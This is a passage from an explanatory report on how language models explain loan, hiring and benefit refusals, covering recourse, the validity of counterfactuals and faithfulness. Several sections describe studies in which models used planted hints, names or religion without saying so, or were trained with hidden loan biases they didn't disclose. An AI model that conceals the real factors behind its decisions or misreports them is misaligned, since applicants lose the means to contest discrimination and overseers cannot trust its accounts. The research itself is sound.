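Advice can also fail because it fixes only one of several problems. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how well 20 language models explain refusals made by seven rule systems, including US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough to disqualify it. A small model, Gemma-4-12B, correctly explained that the family's assets were above the limit, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would still be refused because of the home.

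Arunkumar V counts an explanation as offering recourse if some change to the facts it names would lead to approval. To pass, it has to name at least one changeable fact from every independent ground for the refusal. In cases with more than one ground, results varied greatly by model:

| Models | Explanations offering recourse |
| --- | --- |
| Five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92–99% |
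| Four mid-sized open models | 44–97% |
| Eleven small open models | 23–70% |

Even the commercial models averaged only 84% when there were four or more grounds. The test is also lenient, because an explanation passes if any change to the named facts would work, whether or not the model suggested that change. Arunkumar V asked three of the small models what the person should change and applied their suggestions exactly. Only 17–21% of the explanations led to approval. When 13 models, including two of the commercial ones, wrote directly to the person, their advice worked as written in 8–56% of cases.

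A validity check would catch this failure, because the rule system would refuse the altered application again. Checking that the stated reason is true does not catch it. Across all 20 models, whether an explanation cited a real ground predicted no better than chance whether it offered recourse.

The models in this study explained an outside system, as in arrangement (b), and were given its rules. Without the rules, the strongest open model fell from 97% to 58%. Giving three small models a computed list of every ground raised their average to 95%, which supports leaving the search for reasons to a program. The cases cover all combinations of facts evenly, so the percentages do not measure how often real applicants would receive bad advice.

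Some refused applicants have no recourse. In the three benefit systems, facts the applicant could not change were enough to force the refusal in 45–86% of the cases with several grounds. The correct answer for these applicants is that no change they could make would help. Arunkumar V did not measure how often models tell them this.

### Who chooses the advice

Even after a lender rules out impossible and short-lived changes, many true counterfactuals usually remain, including some that combine several changes. Ustun and colleagues reduce these to a "flipset", which lists the easiest change for each combination of facts that could lead to approval. Three facts have seven possible combinations and ten have 1,023, so someone still has to choose among them.

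Barocas and colleagues worry mainly that the lender makes this selection. For example, a loan decision usually includes an interest rate, so a lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for the loan that earns the lender the most, and she might never learn that a different change would have got her a cheaper one. A lender could also choose a true counterfactual to distract from an embarrassing reason.

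Even a well-meaning lender may choose badly. An applicant may want a new job for its health insurance, which matters more to him than a loan. To take this into account, the lender would need to know about his health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here, because a lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their choices.

They also doubt that models behave as simply as advice implies. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waited too long would fail. Lenders can prevent this by building models in which an increase in a favourable factor, such as years in a job, never lowers the score. They can easily build this rule into a scoring formula, but not into a general-purpose language model.

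Letting applicants state their own limits is a fairly good reply to the privacy paradox. In the user study behind *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), a distance measure weighted by each participant's priorities closely matched the changes they preferred. One participant ruled out raising their income by more than 20%, because that would require a new job. A lender that knew this limit could avoid the mistake described at the start of this section without knowing anything else about the person's life. However, the study measured which options people say they prefer. Better evidence would come from the research Barocas and colleagues called for, which would follow refused applicants over time to see which actions get them accepted.

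Offering applicants more options also makes the lender's model easier to reconstruct. Ustun and colleagues propose calculating how many answers a reconstruction would take, which could help a lender decide how many it can safely give.

The objection about power is harder to answer with better software, because every search needs a measure of how hard each change is for the applicant, and the lender chooses that measure. Barocas and colleagues propose legal remedies. At a minimum, they want lenders to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like the one a lawyer owes a client.

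### Whether the law requires recourse

None of the US, EU or UK rules described so far gives rejected applicants a general right to be told how to get accepted, or to be accepted if they follow a firm's advice.

US credit law comes closest to helping applicants change a decision, because its purpose was partly educational. But a notice under Regulation B can be lawful without giving the applicant a specific target to meet, even if the only reason it lists is a past bankruptcy, which the applicant cannot undo. Under Colorado's rule on missing information, applicants learn what to supply but gain no right to approval if they supply it.

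In the EU, Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR does not directly address advice on changing future decisions. They cite guidelines in which data protection authorities describe tips for lowering an insurance premium as potentially useful, which does not create a duty to provide them. Paragraph 62 of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment supports counterfactuals as a way to understand and contest a decision, whether or not the applicant can act on them. The rights to human review in the Consumer Credit Directive and in UK law do not entitle the applicant to a plan for the next application either.

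Ustun and colleagues argue that lawmakers should treat recourse as a goal in its own right. They suggest requiring lenders either to test whether their models leave people without options or to send every refused person a list of actions that would change the result. The testing requirement seems easier to justify. A universal right to recourse would prevent lenders from refusing people solely because of facts they cannot change, but Ustun and colleagues accept that using such facts can make a model more accurate and harder to manipulate.

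A duty to offer recourse also could not replace the duty to give reasons. Recourse methods search for the facts that are easiest to change, but Barocas and colleagues note that a person may most need to know about the facts that are hardest to change, such as race.

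## Whether the change a model names would flip its own decision

Before recommending a change, a recourse search confirms that the lender's model would accept the altered application. A language model that generates its own counterfactual skips this step. When it writes "With debt payments of $1,100 you would have been approved", it is predicting its own behaviour, because it has not processed an application containing that figure. Several research groups have now tested such predictions.

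### The fresh-conversation test

The test has three steps:

1. The model receives a case and decides it.
2. The tester asks the model to change the case so that it would have decided the other way.
3. The tester submits the changed case to the same model in a new conversation, with the original instructions and nothing else.

The counterfactual is valid if the third step produces the other decision.

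The new conversation matters because a language model's output depends on all the text in the conversation. After step 2, that text includes the refusal and the model's statement that $1,100 would have been enough. If the tester resubmitted the case there, the model might approve it only to be consistent with that statement. An applicant who reapplies would not have this advantage, because the lender's system receives only her new application.

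Only the third step needs a new conversation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of asking for a counterfactual. Keeping the original decision visible to the model while it wrote its answer gave the most valid counterfactuals in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task.

### Measuring how far an answer overshoots

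The test shows whether a counterfactual is valid. To check whether it is also minimal, the tester must know the nearest case that the model would have decided differently. Trying every alternative is impractical because a real application can contain dozens of facts.

Mayne and colleagues got around this by using very small problems. They built three simplified datasets containing every possible combination of a few facts:

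| Dataset | Facts | Question for the model | Combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | Age, education | Does this person earn over $50,000? | 1,920 |
| House prices | Area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | Is the price over $1.5 million? | 1,600 |
| Heart disease | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | Does this person have heart disease? | 1,936 |

They then asked seven models to decide every case, which gave them each model's complete decision boundary. The models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The DeepSeek models and o3 are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

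To compare cases, Mayne and colleagues used Gower's distance. For numerical facts, it divides the change in each fact by that fact's full range and averages the results. Identical cases are at distance 0, and cases at opposite extremes on every fact are at distance 1. The excess distance of a valid counterfactual *x′* is then

*d*(*x*, *x′*) − *d*(*x*, *x\**)

where *x* is the original case and *x\** is the nearest case with the other result. A minimal counterfactual has an excess distance of 0.

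Suppose incomes in the lender's data span $100,000, time in the job spans 20 years and monthly debt payments span $4,000. The nearest approved case then has $2,000 more income, and its distance is (0.02 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.007. A model might instead answer, "With an income of $90,000 and no debts, you would have been approved." The distance of that case is (0.42 + 0 + 0.30) ÷ 3 = 0.24. Its excess distance is about 0.23, so the answer overshoots the boundary by almost a quarter of the data's span.

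### Two ways to fail

When Mayne and colleagues simply asked for a change that would flip the decision, the models nearly always gave a valid one. On the income data, 97.14% of the answers were valid on average. Every counterfactual from o3 was valid on all three datasets, but most were far larger than necessary:

| o3's answers | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any change: mean excess distance | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
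| Any change: exactly minimal | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest change: mean excess distance, valid answers only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Smallest change: exactly minimal | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

Across all models and datasets, only 2.89% of the freely chosen counterfactuals were minimal. The models often chose extreme values instead. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the data in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Almost any model would value that house above $1.5 million, so a reader learns very little from the answer about where o3's boundary lies.

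The answer "$90,000 and no debts" has the same fault. It is certainly true, because it gives the applicant a score of 90 + 4 − 0 = 94, but she needed only 30. It would also be a weak explanation under paragraph 62 of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which emphasizes the extent of a change.

In a second set of prompts, Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would flip the decision, defined the distance measure, and gave the permitted range of each fact. The valid answers were much closer to the boundary than before, but far fewer answers were valid. On the income data, average validity fell to 36.30%, and o3 reached only around 40%. The share of exactly minimal answers rose to 14.9% across all models and datasets, but no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

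In the loan example, this is the answer "With debt payments of $1,150 a month, you would have been approved", when payments at that level would still leave the applicant one point short. This failure is worse for her than overshooting, because the advice looks modest and achievable and gives her no reason to doubt it, while the figure in an overshooting answer might make her suspicious.

Any estimate that aims for the boundary will sometimes fall short. If a model's guesses fell short as often as they went too far, about half would be valid. The average of 36% suggests that the models tend to name changes that are too small. This tendency was much stronger on house prices, where only about 15% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers were valid. A lender could tell the model to add a safety margin, but would need to know the size of the typical error to choose one.

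Mayne and colleagues did not measure how far the invalid answers fell short of the decision boundary, so some may have missed it narrowly and others by a wide margin.

### What the errors do not come from

A counterfactual might fail because the model decides the same case differently from one run to the next, so one that was right when the model wrote it could be wrong on retesting. Mayne and colleagues checked this by writing 50 versions of the income question and collecting Llama 3.3 70B's decisions under each. Of the counterfactuals that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions.

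The decisions varied in a narrow band around the boundary. This matters little for most cases but more for minimal counterfactuals, which lie in that band by definition. An applicant who does exactly what a minimal counterfactual requires could be approved or refused depending on how the lender words its instructions to the model, so one successful rerun is fairly weak evidence that the change would flip the decision.

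The distance measure was not the main obstacle either. In 1,000 trials, Mayne and colleagues gave the models a house and four alternatives and asked which alternative was closest by Gower's distance. The reasoning models were right 98–100% of the time, and the others 58–72%. Difficulty with the arithmetic may explain some of the weaker models' errors, but o3 scored 100% on this task and still usually failed to name a valid minimal change.

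The models seem to lack the ability to predict their own decisions. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of the reasoning that the larger DeepSeek model wrote before answering. The model compared candidate changes and calculated their distances correctly, but it never checked whether its own decision would change. It often referred to the decision boundary of an outside model that it could not inspect.

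Mayne and colleagues then gave the model a six-step plan in which it had to propose a change, predict its own decision and revise the change if necessary. Validity on house prices rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and excess distance also rose, from 0.025 to 0.033. The model now predicted its own decisions, but was often wrong. They suggest that this is unsurprising, because standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

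The overall pattern also held with three other distance measures, 20 rewordings of the request and more random sampling, though Mayne and colleagues ran the first two checks only on Llama 3.3 70B and house prices. The main limitation is the artificial data. They expect models to do worse with more facts. That is plausible for minimal counterfactuals, since a model would have more combinations to choose from. But more facts also give a model more ways to cross the boundary, so large, valid changes might remain easy to find.

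### Words are easier than numbers

Most other studies of self-generated counterfactuals use text, and their results look better. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) were the first to study such counterfactuals, in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* They proposed checking several kinds of self-explanation against the model's own later answers, and found none that was reliable in general. When the task was to judge whether a review was positive or negative, counterfactuals worked better for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and masking important words for Falcon 40B.

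In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested three small models on film reviews and food recalls. One review read, "Hints are made to the audience that this film could be a blast ..." and Llama 3 8B classified it as negative. When asked to flip its assessment with as few changes as possible, the model replaced the review's second sentence with "And indeed, these are more than just hints." Randl and colleagues concluded that such counterfactuals can be highly faithful and close to the original, but that someone has to check each one.

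A review like this is an easier test than a loan application. Reversing "Alas" and "only" would make the review positive to almost any reader, so a model can find that change without information about its own decision-making. Naming the debt payment that would have led to approval is harder because the answer depends on where the model's own threshold lies between $1,200 and zero, and general knowledge of English or lending does not settle that. An application can contain both kinds of fact, so a model may do reasonably well with "if your application had included a payslip" and badly with "if you had earned $50,000".

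Kalyvas and colleagues ran the newest direct repeat of the test, also on text. They used ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between one billion and just over 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The models classified film reviews and judged how two sentences relate logically. The prompts always asked for minimal edits, and larger models' edits were much more likely to flip their own decisions. Across these models, each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of edits that did so, after allowing for the task, model family and prompt.

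Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its results. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. A larger model may be better at recognising which words express a judgement but no better at finding a numerical threshold. Kalyvas and colleagues also could not measure minimality exactly, because nobody can list every possible edit to a review, so they measured only how much of the original text remained.

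In one version of the test, the model first named the main reasons for its decision and then changed those parts of the text. The edits were smaller and more closely matched the passages that people had marked as important, but they were less likely to flip the decision. A lender might naturally draft a refusal letter this way, asking the model for reasons first and a counterfactual second, but in this test that order made the counterfactuals less reliable even though they looked better.

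*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier work to models of up to 70 billion parameters and a third task. It finds that the counterfactuals are not necessarily valid, proposes sampling many varied candidates and testing each one, and gives a formula for estimating how many attempts are needed. In the simplest case, where each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one valid counterfactual in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With the 36% success rate from the income data, seven attempts would give a 96% chance.

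Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a model that underestimates the necessary change once will probably do so again. Sampling also finds a valid answer without showing that it is the smallest change that would work. If an outside test selects among the candidates, the counterfactual is no longer self-generated.

### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have since replaced all those that Mayne and colleagues tested in 2025. No published study appears to have repeated their measurement of the complete boundary on the leading models of 2026, or run the fresh-conversation test on real loan or job applications that a current model refused. Four newer studies address related questions.

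*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), from the bank BNY, is the study closest to finance. It tested eight versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 100 invented client profiles with 18 facts each. For each client, the models chose one of 13 financial advisors and named the three facts that had most influenced the choice. In a second task, they rated how risky a prompt was. Pawar and colleagues then changed one fact at a time and submitted each altered case three times.

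A comparison using Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 replaced each named fact with the most different value available. Changing the fact that the model ranked first altered the output 61.5% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the second and 32.2% for the third. The ranking was therefore informative, but even an extreme change to the supposedly most important fact often made no difference. Replacing a fact with a similar value had even less effect. A lender therefore can't safely turn "the main factor was your income" into "with a different income you would have been approved". These results are not failed counterfactuals, however, because the rankings did not include a prediction that changing any one of these facts would alter the result.

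The most favourable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which shares a lead author with the 2025 study. It covers 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model decided a case and explained its decision. A second model then predicted, once with the explanation and once without it, how the first would decide a case that differed in at most two facts. Sources for the 7,000 pairs of cases include census data on income, employee records used to predict who will leave, and the results of a bank's marketing campaign.

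The study measures the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations were also more useful than explanations other models wrote for the same decisions, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contained some information specific to the model that wrote them, beyond sensible remarks about the case.

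However, 5–15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. The figure was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. On the income data, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the second case had a different level of education, and 1.25 times as likely when it had a different occupation. Lenders and employers would often want to mention education and occupation.

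*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests an easier task than the one behind the 2025 result, so it does not overturn that result. An explanation such as "her debts are high for her income" helps someone guess how the model will treat a similar applicant with lower debts. Such guesses can be right far more often than chance even if the explanation doesn't indicate whether $1,150 or $1,100 is enough. The study therefore supports a letter that describes only the direction of an influence better than it supports one that gives a number.

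Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, reach a more negative conclusion by asking models about their behaviour in general. They measured how often 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, did certain things under different conditions, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. (Three of the 12 are the same underlying models with reasoning switched on.) They then asked each model to predict its own rates and calculated the correlation with the measured ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship:

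| What the prediction came from | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its measured behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same questions, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

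A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI in general. The leading models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones. For harmful behaviour, models also gave lower rates for themselves than for a generic AI system.

One of the nine tests, DiscrimEval, measured demographic bias across different kinds of decision. Results differed considerably between models, so an accurate self-report would have been specific to each model. Yet when the models had only a description of the test, the correlation between their self-reports and their measured results was −0.11. A lender that asks its model whether it treats groups differently should put little weight on the reply.

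These results are compatible with the more favourable study. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* asked for an account of one decision with the case in front of the model. A refusal letter is closer to the second task. But a counterfactual also requires the model to predict its decision in a case it has not decided, and the self-reports in Blandfort and Pawar's study were weak at this kind of prediction.

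Arunkumar V tested even newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but had them explain outside rules rather than their own decisions. When four open models reasoned at length first, the share of their explanations that offered recourse rose from 40–77% to 89–99%. Mayne and colleagues had found no such benefit in 2025. The likely reason for the difference is that a model can work through rules written in its prompt but cannot read its own decision boundary. Strong results on outside rules are therefore little evidence of how well a language model explains its own refusals.

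### Training models to predict themselves

If models fail because nothing in their training rewards self-prediction, developers could add such a reward. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically generates the examples this training would need. The system looks for surprising behaviour in a model's responses, proposes causes, edits the prompt and measures what changes. In 26 of 30 responses, for example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function that produces random numbers. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

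Karvonen and colleagues used the repeated runs to separate real effects from chance. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by 15 points or less. They then trained two models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour.

Training improved both models substantially, including on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. They reached about the same level as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that was given only the conversation and the proposed edit. In a further test, a model trained on data about a second model predicted that model's behaviour as well as the second model itself did after the same training. Karvonen and colleagues therefore found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour. This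 conflicts somewhat with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which found an advantage for self-explanations. The two studies differ too much in method to show which is right about credit decisions.

Training can also change the behaviour that a model is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also altered the behaviour, so the model's predictions partly described how it acted before training. A lender that trained its model this way might get counterfactuals that fit the previous version's decisions better than the new version's.

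*Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations keep up when training changes its behaviour. Suppose a model originally answers A when its prompt contains a hint and B when it does not. Researchers train it to say that removing the hint changes its answer, but by the end of training it answers B in both cases, so the statement is no longer true. The paper compares trained models' explanations with their old and new behaviour, and reports that the explanations track the new behaviour even though the training examples still describe the old. That is a more hopeful result than Blandfort and Pawar's, but the models had to say whether removing a known hint would change their answer, not find the income at which a refusal becomes an approval.

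Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write open-ended explanations, which are closer to what a lender would want for a letter. These explanations helped weak models predict the trained model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the yes-or-no predictions are not useful in themselves, because anyone who can run the model can test the edit directly. A lender that uses a model to decide applications can do this, and one rerun takes about as much computation as the original decision.

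## Whether a model's account names the factors it used

Arunkumar V found that an explanation can give a true reason and still lead to bad advice. In the postcode example, by contrast, the advice about debt payments works, but the explanation leaves out the factor that counted most against the applicant.

To find an omission like this, someone has to suspect a particular factor, change only that factor, and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the model's explanation ought to mention the factor. Most studies apply this test to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but an applicant would more likely receive a short explanation drawn from the final answer.

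### Planted hints

The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added features to prompts to push models towards particular answers, for example by attributing an answer to an expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach on two reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. The procedure is roughly this:

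1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the question again with a hint added, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C.
3. If it switches to C, the testers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint and counted only the answers that switched when a hint was added, since those show that the hint had an effect. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed account can still be incomplete.

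Young ran a similar test on 12 newer or comparable models and found much higher rates, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. But DeepSeek-R1 also scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young says the likely reasons are more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of a mention. A second method of classifying the same answers raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Because the rates depend so heavily on the test, the rise from 25% to 89.9% does not establish progress.

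How often models mentioned a hint also depended on the type of hint. They mentioned a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time and a claim about their own earlier answer 35.5% of the time.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers, using a rough keyword search. It found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but some may have left it out because the prompt asked them only to select an answer. Either way, a lender that writes its letter from the final answer and discards the reasoning could lose the only mention of a factor.

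Asking a model directly is not a reliable way to learn which factors it used. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which reasoning models used a hint but answered that they had not seen one.

### Incomplete explanations

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that these tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. Any short account of a model's calculation has to leave things out. If a hint is missing for that reason, it should appear in some of the explanations when the model gives several.

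Generating more explanations sometimes made it more likely that at least one would mention a hint the model had been given. In one study of three small models, the estimated chance that at least one of 16 explanations would mention a professor's opinion was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference when the hints were in the question's metadata or in visual marks. The study also found that a model's reasoning could carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

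This is a good reason not to call every such explanation false, but it does not help a lender much. An incomplete list can break the CFPB commentary's rule against leaving out a principal reason, even if every item on it is true. And if one explanation out of 16 mentions the applicant's postcode, the lender has reason to test the postcode but can't tell from the texts alone whether that explanation is right.

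### Names on résumés

Exam questions are very different from decisions about people. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from information technology and asked whether to interview the candidates. They changed only the names, to suggest a different race or gender, and always instructed the model not to discriminate.

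With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates between the groups rose to as much as 12 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, the difference rose from about 2 points to 11.

The differences consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They persisted when Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity from Meta's description of its culture.

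Making models reason first did not reliably remove racial gaps. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o showed gaps of 6–9 points when they answered only yes or no with Meta's description in the prompt. The gaps disappeared when the models explained their thinking before deciding, but returned when the prompt included an instruction to be highly selective.

Where the gaps were statistically significant, Karvonen and Marks searched the written explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. Neither check found any mention of race or gender. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where Black and female candidates had interview rates 10–11 points higher. Changing the name flipped the decision for 63 résumés, and the reasoning never acknowledged race or gender. A summary of the work, *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*, reports over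 1,000 responses in total with no such acknowledgment.

Chance alone would not make the 63 flips favour the same groups so consistently, though some of them could be ordinary variation between runs. A more serious limitation is that the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, which a real employer would include and which might change the size of the gaps.

Removing names might not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks also anonymised résumés and added membership of a college alumni group. Models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black institutions Howard or Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

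That result points to a weakness in changing one factor at a time. Suppose a résumé's name and college both suggest the candidate's race, and either one is enough to change the model's decision. Changing only the name would have no effect, and the tester might wrongly conclude that race did not matter. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the same problem in credit, where replacing one of two facts leaves a penalty in place if either fact alone triggers it.

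### Religion, gender and tone in loan applications

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for undisclosed factors and applied it to hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. One language model reads a few applications and suggests factors that might matter. For each factor, the system writes two versions of each application it tests, such as one from a man and one from a woman, and submits both to the model under test.

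The system then counts how many decisions flip in each direction. If a factor has no effect, the flips are random and the two counts should be about equal. If the counts differ by more than chance would explain, the system checks the reasoning behind the flipped decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues call the factor undisclosed if the model cites it in no more than 30% of those responses.

All seven models had undisclosed factors in at least one of the three tasks. The loan results were:

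| Applicants the models favoured | Models affected | Difference in approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 points |
| People with better English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 points |
| People who wrote more formally | 2 | 3.3–4.4 points |
| Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 points |
| Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 points |

In Claude Sonnet 4, the religious difference was 3.7 percentage points, meaning that across 2,500 pairs, about 92 more decisions flipped in favour of minority religions than against them. Only 12.4% of the responses with flipped decisions cited religion.

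In one pair, the applications had the same finances and differed only in one sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the debt-to-income ratio as decisive in the application it refused, but as outweighed by good credit in the one it approved. A refusal letter based on that reasoning would give no sign that religion affected the decision. It would name the debt-to-income ratio, which is specific, relevant and in the file, and lower debts might even have changed the result.

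The test is lenient in that it counts a factor as disclosed even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast cited demographic factors far more often than the other models, but in loan decisions it sometimes described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a factor did change the decision, that statement would be worse than not mentioning the factor.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the system by giving Gemma 3 27B secret biases, and the system detected 85% of them. But it can find only factors that a person or model proposes, and some of those it finds may be legitimate. The applications were synthetic, so the percentages are not estimates for real lenders.

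Researchers have seen similar omissions in models they deliberately biased. Arditi and colleagues trained models to approve all Canadian loan applicants, and the models learned to do so without mentioning it in their reasoning, according to the summary of Karvonen and Marks's work.

No comparable published test of insurance decisions appears to exist. An insurer's model receives many of the same facts as a lender's, so similar omissions are plausible, but the loan figures do not show how common they would be.

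### Signs of improvement

Newer models may have less bias for their explanations to omit. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on more than 24,000 paired job postings each. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white candidates by 2.12 points, a 2024 model favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and a 2026 model showed no significant racial gap. However, the study measured decisions, not explanations, and Karvonen and Marks's results show that a gap absent under one prompt can be large under another.

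There is also some evidence that models explain their choices better when they reason more. In their study of matching clients with financial advisors, Pawar and colleagues also scored each fact about a client by hiding the others and recording how often the model still chose the same advisor. With GPT-5.4's reasoning switched off, 76% of responses left out a fact that scored higher than one of the three the model named. At the highest reasoning setting, 40% did.

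An omission rate of 40% is a large improvement, but it would still be far too high for a refusal letter. The other models did not do consistently better. When Pawar and colleagues instead changed one fact at a time, Claude Opus 4.6 left out a more influential fact in 51% of responses and Sonnet 5 in 64%.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning is a good reflection of what the model goes on to do. This general assessment is encouraging, but it doesn't include how often the model discloses the factors it used in decisions about people. No published study appears to have repeated the hiring and loan tests for undisclosed factors on the leading models of late 2026.

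These rates also depend on what counts as influence. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to a risk score, but only when they occur together. Overdue debts add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value, a common method, splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 points to each factor, so a letter with two reasons would list overdue debts and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. The letter would therefore pass a test based on Shapley values but fail one based on the effect of correcting each factor, though both tests are reasonable.

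### When a name tips the result

Suppose a model scores loan applications like the formula in the worked example, but also takes off two points for names it associates with a certain ethnic group. An applicant earns $48,000, has been in her job for one year and pays $1,100 a month on her debts. She would have had exactly 30 points and passed, but her name reduces her score to 28. If applicants who just pass lose no points for their names, the commentary's method gives this comparison:

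| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just pass | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 48 | 46 | +2 |
| Time in the job | 4 | 12 | −8 |
| Debt payments | −22 | −28 | +6 |
| Name | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 28 | 30 | −2 |

Length of employment is her biggest shortfall, and she would have passed with 1.5 years in the job. A letter that gave this reason and this advice would be entirely right about the advice but only partly right about the reason, because it would omit the only other factor on which she fell short. Without that two-point shortfall, the lender would have approved her. The lender could argue that two points are too few to count as a principal reason, but that is hard to defend when they decided the result.

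Even if the lender won that argument, it would have treated her worse because of her ethnicity, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids. The notice would have concealed this from her. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the duty to give reasons can't discourage discrimination if the lender can give an innocent reason instead of the real one. With a language model, the lender may do this in good faith, because nobody at the firm knows the real reason.

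Notices may matter more to borrowers since the CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the amendment removed the effects test, which covered neutral policies that disadvantage a protected group, but kept the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A borrower who relies on that ban needs evidence of how the lender treated her, but she usually sees only her own application and can't compare it with an identical one under another name.

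The same problem will arise under Colorado's rules if an employer's letter cites management experience when the candidate's name changed the outcome. This is true whichever group the bias favors, since US discrimination law also protects white and male candidates. In the EU, the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires a description of the procedure "actually applied" to the candidate's data, which a letter that mentioned only experience would not provide.

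### How people explain their choices

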